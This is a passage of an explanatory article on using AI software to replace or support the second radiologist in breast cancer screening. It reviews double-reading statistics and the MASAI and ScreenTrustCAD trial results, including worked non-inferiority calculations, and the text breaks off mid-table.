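# AI in place of one of the two human readers in breast cancer screening

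## Why do two people read each mammogram, and which part can AI take over?

Breast cancer screening uses X-ray images called mammograms to find tumours in women without symptoms, while the tumours are small and easier to treat. Germany, Norway and Denmark invite women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and England invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Large randomised trials in the 1970s and 1980s found 20 to 25% fewer breast cancer deaths among women invited to screening, according to the German programme's annual report, Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie's *Jahresbericht Evaluation 2023* (2025). In most European programmes two radiologists, doctors who specialise in interpreting medical images, read each mammogram, while in the United States usually only one does. Since 2021 researchers in Sweden, Denmark and Germany have tested whether artificial intelligence (AI) can take over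 part of this reading.

### One mammogram, step by step

When a woman attends breast screening in Germany, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Two radiologists then separately compare the images with any earlier ones and decide whether anything looks suspicious. This is called double reading; in single reading, only one radiologist checks the images. If both radiologists call the mammogram normal, the programme contacts her again in two years. If either flags it, a group of radiologists meets for a consensus discussion to decide whether to call her back for more tests, which is known as a recall. British programmes call this step arbitration and often leave it to a third reader. The tests at a recall are magnified X-ray views, ultrasound or an MRI scan. Only if the finding still looks suspicious does a doctor perform a biopsy,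 taking a tissue sample with a needle. *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* (2024), published alongside a German study, describes this pathway.

The steps differ in other countries. In Norway, radiologists score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or higher from either reader sends the mammogram to the consensus discussion. In the United Kingdom, the second reader can often see the first reader's decision, so the two readings are not always independent.

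The consensus discussion dismisses many of the women sent to it. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the screens of 487,118 Norwegian women. Out of every 1,000, about 103 went to the discussion, which dismissed 62 and recalled 41. Some of those dismissals were mistakes, or look like mistakes afterwards. Of the 911 women who developed cancer before their next screen, 117 had been dismissed at consensus.

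### How rare cancer is in a reader's day

The German programme carried out 3.12 million examinations in 2023. Per 1,000 women, radiologists recalled 40 and recommended a biopsy for 11, and about 6 turned out to have cancer. Units recalled 108 per 1,000 women at a first screen, when there are no older images to compare, and 28 at later screens.

Recall rates vary more between countries than cancer rates do. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) lists about 20 recalls per 1,000 under ordinary double reading in a Swedish trial and 25 in Denmark's Capital Region. England finds more cancers per screen, 9.0 per 1,000 in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). One likely reason is that tumours there have three years to grow between invitations instead of two.

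The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that a reader should handle between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year. At 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, that workload would include 21 to 66 cancers a year, and more than half of all 100-mammogram sessions would include none.

### What the second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had read without knowing each other's assessment. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader led to the recall of another 612 women, 82 with cancer and 530 without. This raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, with about 1,200 additional readings and six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer found.

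The number of false alarms was probably high because that Dutch region had no consensus discussion and recalled every woman whom either radiologist flagged. By contrast, in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women in England, the first reader wanted to recall 9.57% of women at a first screen and 3.90% at later ones, but the programme recalled only 7.52% and 3.01% after the second reading and arbitration. So a second reader with arbitration can lower recalls as well as raise detection.

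In the Norwegian data, 23% of the cancers found at screening had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. That radiologist was sometimes the first reader and sometimes the second, so removing one of them would lose roughly half of the 23%, which is close to the Dutch result (82 of 698, or 12%). *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* reports that in an Oslo trial the two readers of ordinary digital mammograms found 146 and 152 cancers separately and 175 between them, so dropping either reader would have lost 13 to 17% of the cancers.

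These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, Coolen and colleagues point out that a radiologist who knows that nobody will check the mammogram afterwards may read it differently, and data from double reading cannot show how. Second, the cancers that only the second reader catches tend to be milder. In the Dutch study, 59% of the invasive ones were of the lowest grade, against 40% of those the first reader caught.

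Experts disagree about whether the benefit of double reading is worth the money. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) modelled both options using data from 28,636 Spanish women. According to Coolen and colleagues, Posso's group found no significant gain in detection from double reading and judged it not cost-effective. In the Netherlands, radiologists account for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a screen, so dropping one would save little. The European Commission's guidelines still suggest double reading, with moderate certainty.

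### Too few radiologists

Screening programmes don't have enough people to read mammograms. England screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25, a tenth more than the year before, which took 4.3 million readings at two per woman. Germany needs over 6 million readings. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and forecasts 40% by 2028, even though specially trained radiographers also read mammograms there.

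The number of radiologists per person is only a rough guide to whether a country has enough people to read mammograms. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, the EU average is 12.7 and Denmark has 15.8, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows*. Yet *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that Denmark is so short of breast radiologists that its health authority recommended replacing the first reader with AI, if studies showed that this worked. Demand will grow too, since European guidelines now also suggest screening women aged 45 to 49 and 70 to 74. Double reading takes two specialists' time for each of some 990 healthy women to find 6 with cancer, so it is the obvious place to save time.

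### The measures

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women. It recalls 400 and sends 110 for biopsy, of whom 60 have cancer. Another 20 women, whom the programme had cleared, are diagnosed with cancer before their next screen. These round numbers are invented but close to the German and Norwegian ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back for further tests | 400 of 10,000, or 4% |
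| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 6 per 1,000 |
| False positives | Recalled women who have no cancer | 340 women |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 60 of 400, or 15% |
| PPV of biopsy | Share of women sent for biopsy who have cancer | 60 of 110, or 55% |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, per 1,000 women screened | 2 per 1,000 |
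| Sensitivity | Screen-detected cancers as a share of screen-detected plus interval cancers | 60 of 80, or 75% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall | 9,580 of 9,920, or 97% |

Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram but the readers overlooked or misjudged them, while others only grew afterwards. Kooperationsgemeinschaft Mammographie wants at least 48 months between a screen and the comparison with the cancer registry, so that the count includes late diagnoses. A study can therefore report its detection rate years before its interval cancers.

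In 2023, about 19% of the cancers detected by screening in the German programme were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. That would be 11 or 12 of the 60 in the example. Doctors usually treat DCIS because nobody can tell in advance whether it will become invasive. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime is called overdiagnosis, and it can distort the detection rate and sensitivity. If the programme in the example found 10 more cancers, all of them harmless, and the 20 interval cancers remained, detection would rise to 7 per 1,000 and sensitivity to 78% (70 of 90), but no woman would be better off.

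In trial design, a new method is called non-inferior if a study shows that it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fixed beforehand. For example, if the old method finds 6.0 cancers per 1,000 and the margin is 10%, the lowest acceptable rate is 5.4. A new method that finds 5.8, with statistical uncertainty from 5.5 to 6.1, passes, but the same result with uncertainty from 5.2 to 6.4 does not, because the true rate could be below 5.4.

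### From images to a score, and from a score to an action

A mammography AI is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, adjusting the numbers until mammograms with cancer tend to score high and the others low. In a new examination, the network scores each image, and the software combines these scores into one, often by taking the highest. Many products also mark the areas that raised the score.

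The score only ranks mammograms by suspicion. People set a threshold, and the programme flags mammograms that score above it or sends them to a second reader. Lowering the threshold makes the AI flag more of the cancers but also many more healthy women. Scores from different products are not comparable. Transpara, which several Scandinavian studies used, sorts mammograms into ten bands that each hold roughly a tenth of a screening population, while one Swedish study used a threshold of 53.4 for Insight MMG.

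How researchers choose the threshold matters. Among the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, an Australian team chose a threshold at which the AI would flag about 4% of women, and a Swedish team chose one that would keep the number of consensus discussions the same. A Turkish team chose the threshold that worked best on the same mammograms it was testing, which makes any AI look better than it will on new ones.

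The British CADET II trial compared double reading with single reading aided by computer-aided detection, an older technique that marks suspicious spots. The two methods found almost the same number of cancers, 7.06 and 7.02 per 1,000 women, but the single reader with the software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% under double reading, according to *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*. Studies of neural networks before 2021 were mostly retrospective. Researchers ran the AI on stored mammograms and calculated what would have happened had it been one of the readers. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, report that the best known of these studies, by McKinney and colleagues, found accuracy no worse than before and 88% less work for radiologists. The 88% can only mean the second reader's share, as the first reader would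 still have read everything. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* notes that many of these studies were small and unlike ordinary screening. They also could not show whether the AI was right when it flagged a woman no radiologist had recalled, since nobody had examined her further, or how radiologists behave when they see an AI score.

### Four ways to put AI into the reading

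The later studies used AI in live screening. They differ in who looks at the mammogram and when anyone sees the AI's result.

| Arrangement | Who reads the mammogram | Who sees the AI's output, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Reader replacement (ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden) | One radiologist and the AI | The radiologists in the consensus discussion, after the AI or the reader has flagged the mammogram |
| AI triage with detection support (MASAI, Sweden) | The AI first; then one radiologist for scores 1 to 9, two for score 10 | The radiologists, during the reading, with marks on suspicious spots from score 8 upwards |
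| Normal tags with a safety net (PRAIM, Germany) | Two radiologists, always | Each radiologist: a "normal" tag before the reading, an alert only after calling a highly suspicious mammogram normal |
| AI as an added third reader (Hungary) | Two radiologists and the AI | Radiologists who review the AI's flags once double reading has ended without a recall |

In reader replacement the AI works as the second reader did. The remaining radiologist reads without its help, and a flag from either goes to the consensus discussion, where the radiologists may have to judge a suspicion that no human reader shared. (In ScreenTrustCAD itself two radiologists still read every mammogram, so that the researchers could compare the combinations on the same women.)

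AI triage instead determines how much human attention each mammogram gets. The version used in MASAI, the only randomised trial among these studies, also includes detection support, meaning scores or marks that the radiologist sees while reading. These may help the radiologist find abnormalities, but they could also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one would have judged differently without it.

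The German arrangement keeps both human readers. The software tags roughly 60% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist, and any time saved comes from reading those faster. For the most suspicious 1.5% or so, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist calls one of these normal, a "safety net" alert outlines the suspicious region, and the radiologist can change the verdict or reject the alert.

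Using AI as a third reader, as in Hungary, adds work because someone has to check the additional mammograms it flags. But the programme also finds 5 to 13% more cancers, according to Schiaffino and colleagues.

Researchers have also simulated stricter triage, in which no human looks at the mammograms with the lowest scores and the highest scores trigger a recall automatically. The versions that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed all ran on stored mammograms. In the four live arrangements, at least one radiologist reads every mammogram and radiologists decide on every recall, though in MASAI the default for the top 1% of scores was to recall the woman unless the radiologist saw an obvious false positive.

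## What did Sweden's randomised trial find when most mammograms were read by one radiologist?

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared AI triage with ordinary double reading among 105,934 women in southwest Sweden. Researchers led by Kristina Lång, a breast radiologist at Lund University, enrolled the women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of the two procedures. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in age, risk and everything else that affects cancer, so a difference in results is probably due to how radiologists read the mammograms.

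Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months, and women with a history of breast cancer or a moderate hereditary risk every year. The researchers excluded nobody and announced the trial in the invitation letter. Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening opted out (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*). The participants therefore closely resembled an ordinary Swedish screening population.

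The clinic's image archive assigned each woman to a group only after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which procedure would follow. The radiologists knew, because they could see the AI's scores on their screens. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. A 1, 2 or 3 meant the control group, and a 4, 5 or 6 meant the AI group.

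### How the score set the number of readers

The software was Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. It gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, which determined what happened next:

- **Scores 1 to 7 (low risk):** one radiologist read the mammogram and saw the score, but no marks on the image.
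- **Scores 8 and 9 (intermediate risk):** one radiologist read it, with the score and with marks around suspicious spots.
- **Score 10 (high risk):** two radiologists read it, also with score and marks.
- **Above 9.8 (extra high risk, labelled 10H):** two radiologists read it, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Radiologists could see the score from the start, both in the worklist and next to the images. They first read the mammogram without the marks and switched them on at the end, when each marked spot appeared with its own score between 1 and 98.

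The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare in one group of mammograms and fairly common in another will probably read the two differently, and the researchers hoped this would lead to fewer false alarms in the low-risk group and fewer missed cancers in the high-risk group.

When a mammogram scored 10, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict. Double reading in the control group worked the same way, as is customary in the region. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus discussion between two colleagues, and could recall a woman because of a symptom such as a lump.

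In the AI group, 3,800 women (7.2%) had a score of 10, fewer than the 10% that each band is meant to hold. Of these, 655 were in the 10H category. The software produced no score for another 368 women, who got ordinary double reading. A single radiologist read the remaining mammograms, about 92% of those in the AI group.

### The safety check of 2023

With only one person reading most mammograms, the clinic might have missed more cancers. The researchers therefore planned an early analysis after 80,000 women, and they could have halted the trial if detection in the AI group had dropped to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the clinic's usual rate of about 5.

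Lång and her team published this analysis in 2023. Radiologists had found 244 cancers among 39,996 women in the AI group (6.1 per 1,000) and 203 among 40,024 in the control group (5.1 per 1,000). The AI group's detection rate was clearly above the safety limit, but the limit was low enough that a procedure that found a fifth fewer cancers than usual would also have passed. The more informative comparison, with the control group, showed no sign of a loss, but the apparent gain of 20% just missed statistical significance (p=0.052, where the usual cut-off is 0.05).

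The same publication broke the AI group's cancers down by score.

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, without 10H | 2 | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10H | 2 | 490 | 136 | 4 |

More than half of the cancers were in the 1.2% of women with the highest scores. In the low-risk bands, which held three quarters of the women, a radiologist had to read about 5,000 mammograms, a year's work for many readers, to find one cancer. The table includes only detected cancers, so it doesn't show how many the single readers missed in the lower bands. The researchers had to wait for the interval cancers to learn that.

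Recalls differed just as much. Radiologists recalled 416 women with a score of 10, and half of them had cancer. They recalled 440 women with lower scores, 114 of them because of symptoms, and only 36 had cancer. The radiologists also overrode the default for 10H more often than they followed it, recalling 189 of the 490 women. (Whether the scores and marks swayed them in other ways is a separate matter, which comes up later.)

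### The detection results of 2025

Hernström and her co-authors reported the screening results for the whole trial in 2025. They left out 19 women, for reasons such as not completing the examination or turning out to have lymphoma.

| | AI group (53,043 women) | Control group (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
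| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Consensus discussions | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group's cancer detection rate was 29% higher, and this time the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 9% to 51% (p=0.0021). Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the AI group than in the control group, which corresponds to 76 more cancers and only 7 more false positives. Among women over 60, though, the false-positive rate was somewhat higher with AI.

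The gain grew from 20% in the safety analysis to 29% in the full trial. This increase could easily be chance, because subtracting the earlier counts from the final ones leaves only 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 or so women. It is also possible, as Hernström and colleagues suggest, that the radiologists had got used to the software and come to trust it more as they saw which of its flags turned out to be cancer.

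Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive (270 in the AI group against 217 in the control group) and 23 were in situ (68 against 45), nearly all of them DCIS. The additional invasive cancers were mostly small. Radiologists in the AI group found 226 invasive cancers of up to 20 mm, compared with 168 in the control group, but about the same number of larger ones (44 and 48). They found 206 invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes and 60 that had, compared with 160 and 55 in the control group.

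The researchers also sorted the invasive cancers by molecular subtype, which predicts how a tumour will behave. Luminal A tumours tend to have the best prognosis, and radiologists found 166 of them with AI and 137 without. They found 98 of the more dangerous "non-luminal A" tumours with AI and 77 without, including 16 and 6 triple-negative cancers respectively. The AI group had fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which are often hard to see on a mammogram, but the difference is within the range of chance. Among the DCIS cases, the AI group had more of intermediate grade (29 against 20) and high grade (32 against 20), and each group had three low-grade cases. A later section discusses whether these additional cancers needed to be found.

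The number of readings fell by 44%. In the control group, two readings for each of 52,872 women made 105,744, and nearly all the rest came from consensus discussions, each with two radiologists. In the AI group, every woman had one reading, about 4,200 had a second, and consensus discussions added about 4,000. The reduction could hardly have exceeded half, because every mammogram still needed at least one reader.

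Lång's team counted readings but did not time them. For the first 80,000 women, they estimated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to do the AI group's readings than the control group's, assuming 50 examinations an hour in both. That rate could be too high or too low, because a mammogram with marks to check may take longer to read and one with a score of 2 may take less time.

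### Interval cancers: 82 against 93

The researchers chose the interval cancer rate as the primary outcome because overdiagnosis can inflate the detection rate, and they based the trial's size on that outcome alone. For women not due another screen, they counted cancers diagnosed within two years of their last screen.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group.

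Lång and colleagues set out to show that AI triage was non-inferior, with a margin of 20% more interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women screened at the control group's rate. They say they chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading work saved. Not everyone would judge the same increase tolerable.

The test can be worked through by hand:

1. The AI group had 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women, or 1.55 per 1,000.
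2. The control group had 93 among 52,872, or 1.76 per 1,000.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 0.88. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and the margin of 20% corresponds to a ratio of 1.20.
4. The uncertainty of such a ratio depends almost entirely on the number of cancers. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error is √(1/82 + 1/93), or about 0.151.
5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 0.297. Converting back from logarithms means dividing and multiplying 0.88 by e^0.297, or 1.35. The result is an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, the same as the published one.

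The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the trial met its goal of ruling out, with the usual degree of confidence, that AI triage causes over 20% more interval cancers.

The trial met its margin narrowly. If the AI group had had 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the same calculation would give an upper end of 1.21 and the trial would have failed. It would also have failed if the groups had been equal, since 88 interval cancers in each would give an interval from 0.74 to 1.34. The researchers had expected 100,000 women to give at least an 80% chance of success, so they presumably counted on more interval cancers than occurred, or on an advantage for AI. This doesn't invalidate the result, because they fixed the margin in advance and the interval is inside it. But the finding rests on 175 interval cancers, so it is less secure than the trial's size of over 100,000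 women suggests.

### Why the "12% reduction" is not established

Most news coverage led with a different claim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces the journal's press release, reports that AI cut interval cancers by 12%. That figure is the ratio of 0.88 read as a drop from 1.

The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase, so the data are also compatible with no effect. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if AI triage made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 41 of 100 such trials. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

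The upper end of the confidence interval is below 1.20, which is enough to show that AI triage is not unacceptably worse, but it would have to be below 1.00 to show that AI triage is better. The researchers had listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis, but they acknowledge in their *Lancet* article that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). At these rates, a trial would need roughly 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

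A 12% drop is still the best single estimate from these data, though they are also consistent with no change. A drop would make sense, because some of the cancers that radiologists find early with AI would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen.

### Sensitivity rose, mostly because of the extra detections

In the AI group, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening and another 82 were diagnosed later, so sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% (338 of 420). In the control group it was 73.8% (262 of 355). The difference of 6.7 percentage points is statistically significant (p=0.031). Some reports give it as a 9% increase because 80.5 is 9% more than 73.8.

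The interval cancer rate did not clearly improve, but sensitivity did, because most of its increase came from the additional cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had the same 338 detected cancers but as many interval cancers as the control group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points come from the extra detections and only 2 from the lower number of interval cancers. Detecting harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, as the invented programme in the previous section showed, so the value of the 80.5% figure depends on how many of the additional cancers would have caused harm.

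Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Gommers and her co-authors found that sensitivity was higher with AI in all age groups and at all levels of breast density. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both appear white on a mammogram. Among women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without, Hall reports. Sensitivity did not improve for in situ cancers, at 90.7% with AI (68 of 75) and 91.8% without (45 of 49), according to Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It improved for invasive cancers, at 78% with AI (270 of 345) and 71% without (217 of 306).

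### Fewer large and aggressive interval cancers?

The press release also reported 16% fewer invasive interval cancers, 21% fewer large ones and 27% fewer of the aggressive subtypes. If these reductions were real, they would matter more than the overall 12% reduction, because such cancers are the hardest to treat. Gommers and colleagues present them only "descriptively", meaning they give the counts without testing whether chance could explain the differences. The last column of this table applies the calculation above to those counts.

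| Interval cancers | AI group | Control group | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| Larger than 20 mm or more advanced (T2+) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.52 to 1.21 |
| Non-luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 | 0.49 to 1.08 |

All three intervals include 1. The rows also overlap, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence. A large triple-negative tumour, for instance, counts in every row. The counts for individual subtypes are even smaller, with 12 and 16 triple-negative interval cancers and 23 and 30 of the luminal B type. The pattern is encouraging and a larger study should test it, but it does not yet establish that AI prevents aggressive cancers.

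### What the trial could not separate

The AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most mammograms had one reader instead of two, the radiologists saw a risk score before they began, they could switch on marks for about a quarter of the examinations, and they were told to recall the women with the highest scores. The trial tested these changes together, with no group in which one radiologist read without AI or two radiologists read with the marks. The results therefore don't show how many of the 76 additional cancers came from the marks, the scores or the instruction to recall the highest-scoring women. A programme that used Transpara only to decide who gets a second reader, and showed radiologists nothing else, might not find 29% more cancers.

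Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the AI on the control group's stored mammograms. This would show how radiologists without AI did on mammograms with the same scores as those in the AI group, and so whether knowing the score made radiologists more careful with high-risk mammograms and less careful with the rest. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were already visible at screening.

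The results may not carry over fully to other places. Although the women came from four sites, radiologists at a single clinic in Malmö read all the mammograms. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had worked in breast imaging for over five years, and the clinic let only those with more than two years' experience read alone. All the images came from one model of mammography machine. About 38% of the women were under 50, whereas the German, Norwegian and Danish programmes invite women from 50. The clinic also recalled only about 2% of women before the trial began, half the German rate, and the effect on false alarms might differ in a programme that starts with more of them.

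In the control group, the second radiologist could see the first one's verdict, so the two readings were not independent. In a programme where they are, the second reader may catch more cancers, and AI triage would have a higher standard to match.

Another limit is the software's age. Transpara 1.7.0 was already in use when the trial began in April 2021, and a clinic that buys the product now will probably get a later version. The researchers plan to keep the mammograms so that they can run new versions on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. This can show whether a new version scores the cancers as well as the old one did, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

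Finally, the trial covered only one round of screening. When a clinic introduces a more sensitive method, it first finds a backlog of cancers that the old method would have found a round or two later, and detection may then fall. The trial also did not measure deaths. Lång calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, but the rate can only indicate a change in deaths if it changes itself, and the data don't settle whether it did.

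### Is it enough to start using it?

Gommers and her co-authors conclude that programmes may consider introducing AI-supported screening. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found more cancers and recalled hardly any more healthy women, and interval cancers did not rise by more than the margin. These results make a strong case for a programme that is short of radiologists, even if the true effect on interval cancers is zero rather than a 12% reduction. In the press release, Gommers stresses that the procedure still needs at least one human reader, and Lång calls for caution and continuous monitoring wherever a programme introduces AI.

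Radiologists who were not part of the trial mostly agreed. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026), Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh calls replacing a second human reader in Europe "an excellent use case for AI". She thinks the dependence on one product, Transpara, is less worrying than it looks because other researchers have tested it on diverse populations and different machines, but she notes that the benefit may not last beyond the first round. Stamatia Destounis, who runs a breast clinic in Rochester, New York, also points out the lack of long-term data. Amy Patel of the University of Kansas doubts that the results apply to the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. She also wonders how less experienced readers would do.

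Some commentators claim more than the data show. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant and expects earlier detection and possibly lower mortality if further studies confirm it. Live Science reported that AI had been shown to improve outcomes for breast cancer patients. An expert panel of the European Cancer Prevention Organization was more careful, calling the reduction "nonsignificant" in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The panel still sees a place for AI-supported reading in future screening because of the detection rate, the sensitivity and the reduced workload.

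## What happens when AI takes the second reader's place outright?

In MASAI, only a radiologist could refer women to the consensus discussion. When AI replaces the second reader, the AI can refer them too, even if the human reader saw nothing wrong. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm tested this in the ScreenTrustCAD study and has worked this way since June 2023.

### One group of women, four arrangements

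*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study of 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who came for screening between April 2021 and June 2022. The researchers excluded women with a previous breast cancer or a very high hereditary risk. They also excluded 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software on implants.

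Two radiologists read each mammogram, and unlike in MASAI, neither could see the other's verdict. Insight MMG, an AI system made by the South Korean company Lunit, served as a third reader, and the radiologists could not see its result either. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus. They could see the AI's score and its outlines of suspicious areas only at that stage.

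The researchers had all three verdicts for every woman, so they could work out what each combination of readers would have led to. For one radiologist plus AI, they always used the first radiologist's verdict. Suppose only the second radiologist flagged a woman, the consensus discussion recalled her and a biopsy found cancer. The researchers credited that cancer to double reading by two radiologists, but not to one radiologist plus AI. They credited a cancer that only the AI flagged to every arrangement that included AI.

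This is called a paired design, and it needs far fewer women than a randomised trial. In a randomised trial, one group may by chance contain more women with cancer than the other. In ScreenTrustCAD, all four arrangements covered the same women, so detection could differ only where one arrangement caught a cancer that another missed. The study could therefore measure its difference in detection much more precisely than MASAI, with about half as many women.

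The researchers fixed the AI's threshold before the study began. They ran the software on 6,625 stored examinations from two Stockholm hospitals and chose the score, 53.4, at which one radiologist plus AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists.

### 261 cancers instead of 250

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist plus AI | AI alone | Two radiologists plus AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 4,104 (7.4%) | 4,972 (8.9%) | 3,162 (5.7%) | 6,002 (10.8%) |
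| Women recalled | 1,629 (2.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 861 (1.5%) | 1,716 (3.1%) |
| Recalled women without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| PPV of recall | 15.3% | 16.8% | 28.6% | 15.7% |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |
| Invasive cancers | 195 | 200 | 187 | 206 |
| Invasive, over 2 cm or in the lymph nodes | 77 | 81 | 78 | 82 |
| Cancers relative to two radiologists (95% interval) | 1 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) |

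The main question was whether one radiologist plus AI was non-inferior to two radiologists, defined as finding no more than 15% fewer cancers. The researchers chose 15% because, in an earlier study, the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. That margin is generous, because the second reader contributed only 12% of the cancers in the Dutch data described earlier. A programme that lost 15% would do worse than one that simply dropped the second reader. But the size of the margin turned out not to matter. The lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 0.85, and even for AI alone it was 0.93.

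Dembrower and her co-authors also concluded that one radiologist plus AI was superior to two radiologists, but the evidence for this is thinner. Subtracting the columns of the table shows that the AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed, while the second radiologist flagged 8 that the first radiologist and the AI had missed. Replacing the second radiologist with AI therefore raises the number of cancers detected from 250 to 261, and the claim of superiority depends on those 27 cancers. If the consensus discussion had dismissed two of the AI's 19, the lower end of the confidence interval would have fallen just below 1. The published p-value is 0.017, but on these counts that is the result of a one-sided test, and the more usual two-sided test gives about 0.034. The researchers also did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

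In all 19 cancers, the AI had outlined the spot where the biopsy then found the tumour, so it had not detected them by chance.

ScreenTrustCAD's gain of 4% was much smaller than MASAI's 29%, but the two results can't show which arrangement finds more cancers, because the hospitals, the software and the women differed. One reason for the smaller gain may be that the ScreenTrustCAD researchers had set their threshold for a gain of 2%. Another may be that their radiologists read without the scores, marks and recall instruction used in MASAI.

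### How more flags led to fewer recalls

One radiologist plus AI flagged 868 more women than two radiologists did, an increase of 21%, but the hospital would have recalled 73 fewer. Comparing the women whom only the second radiologist flagged with those whom only the AI flagged explains why. The figures for both groups can be calculated from the totals above.

| | Flagged only by the second radiologist | Flagged only by the AI |
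|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,030 | 1,898 |
| Recalled after the consensus discussion | 160 | 87 |
| Had cancer | 8 | 19 |

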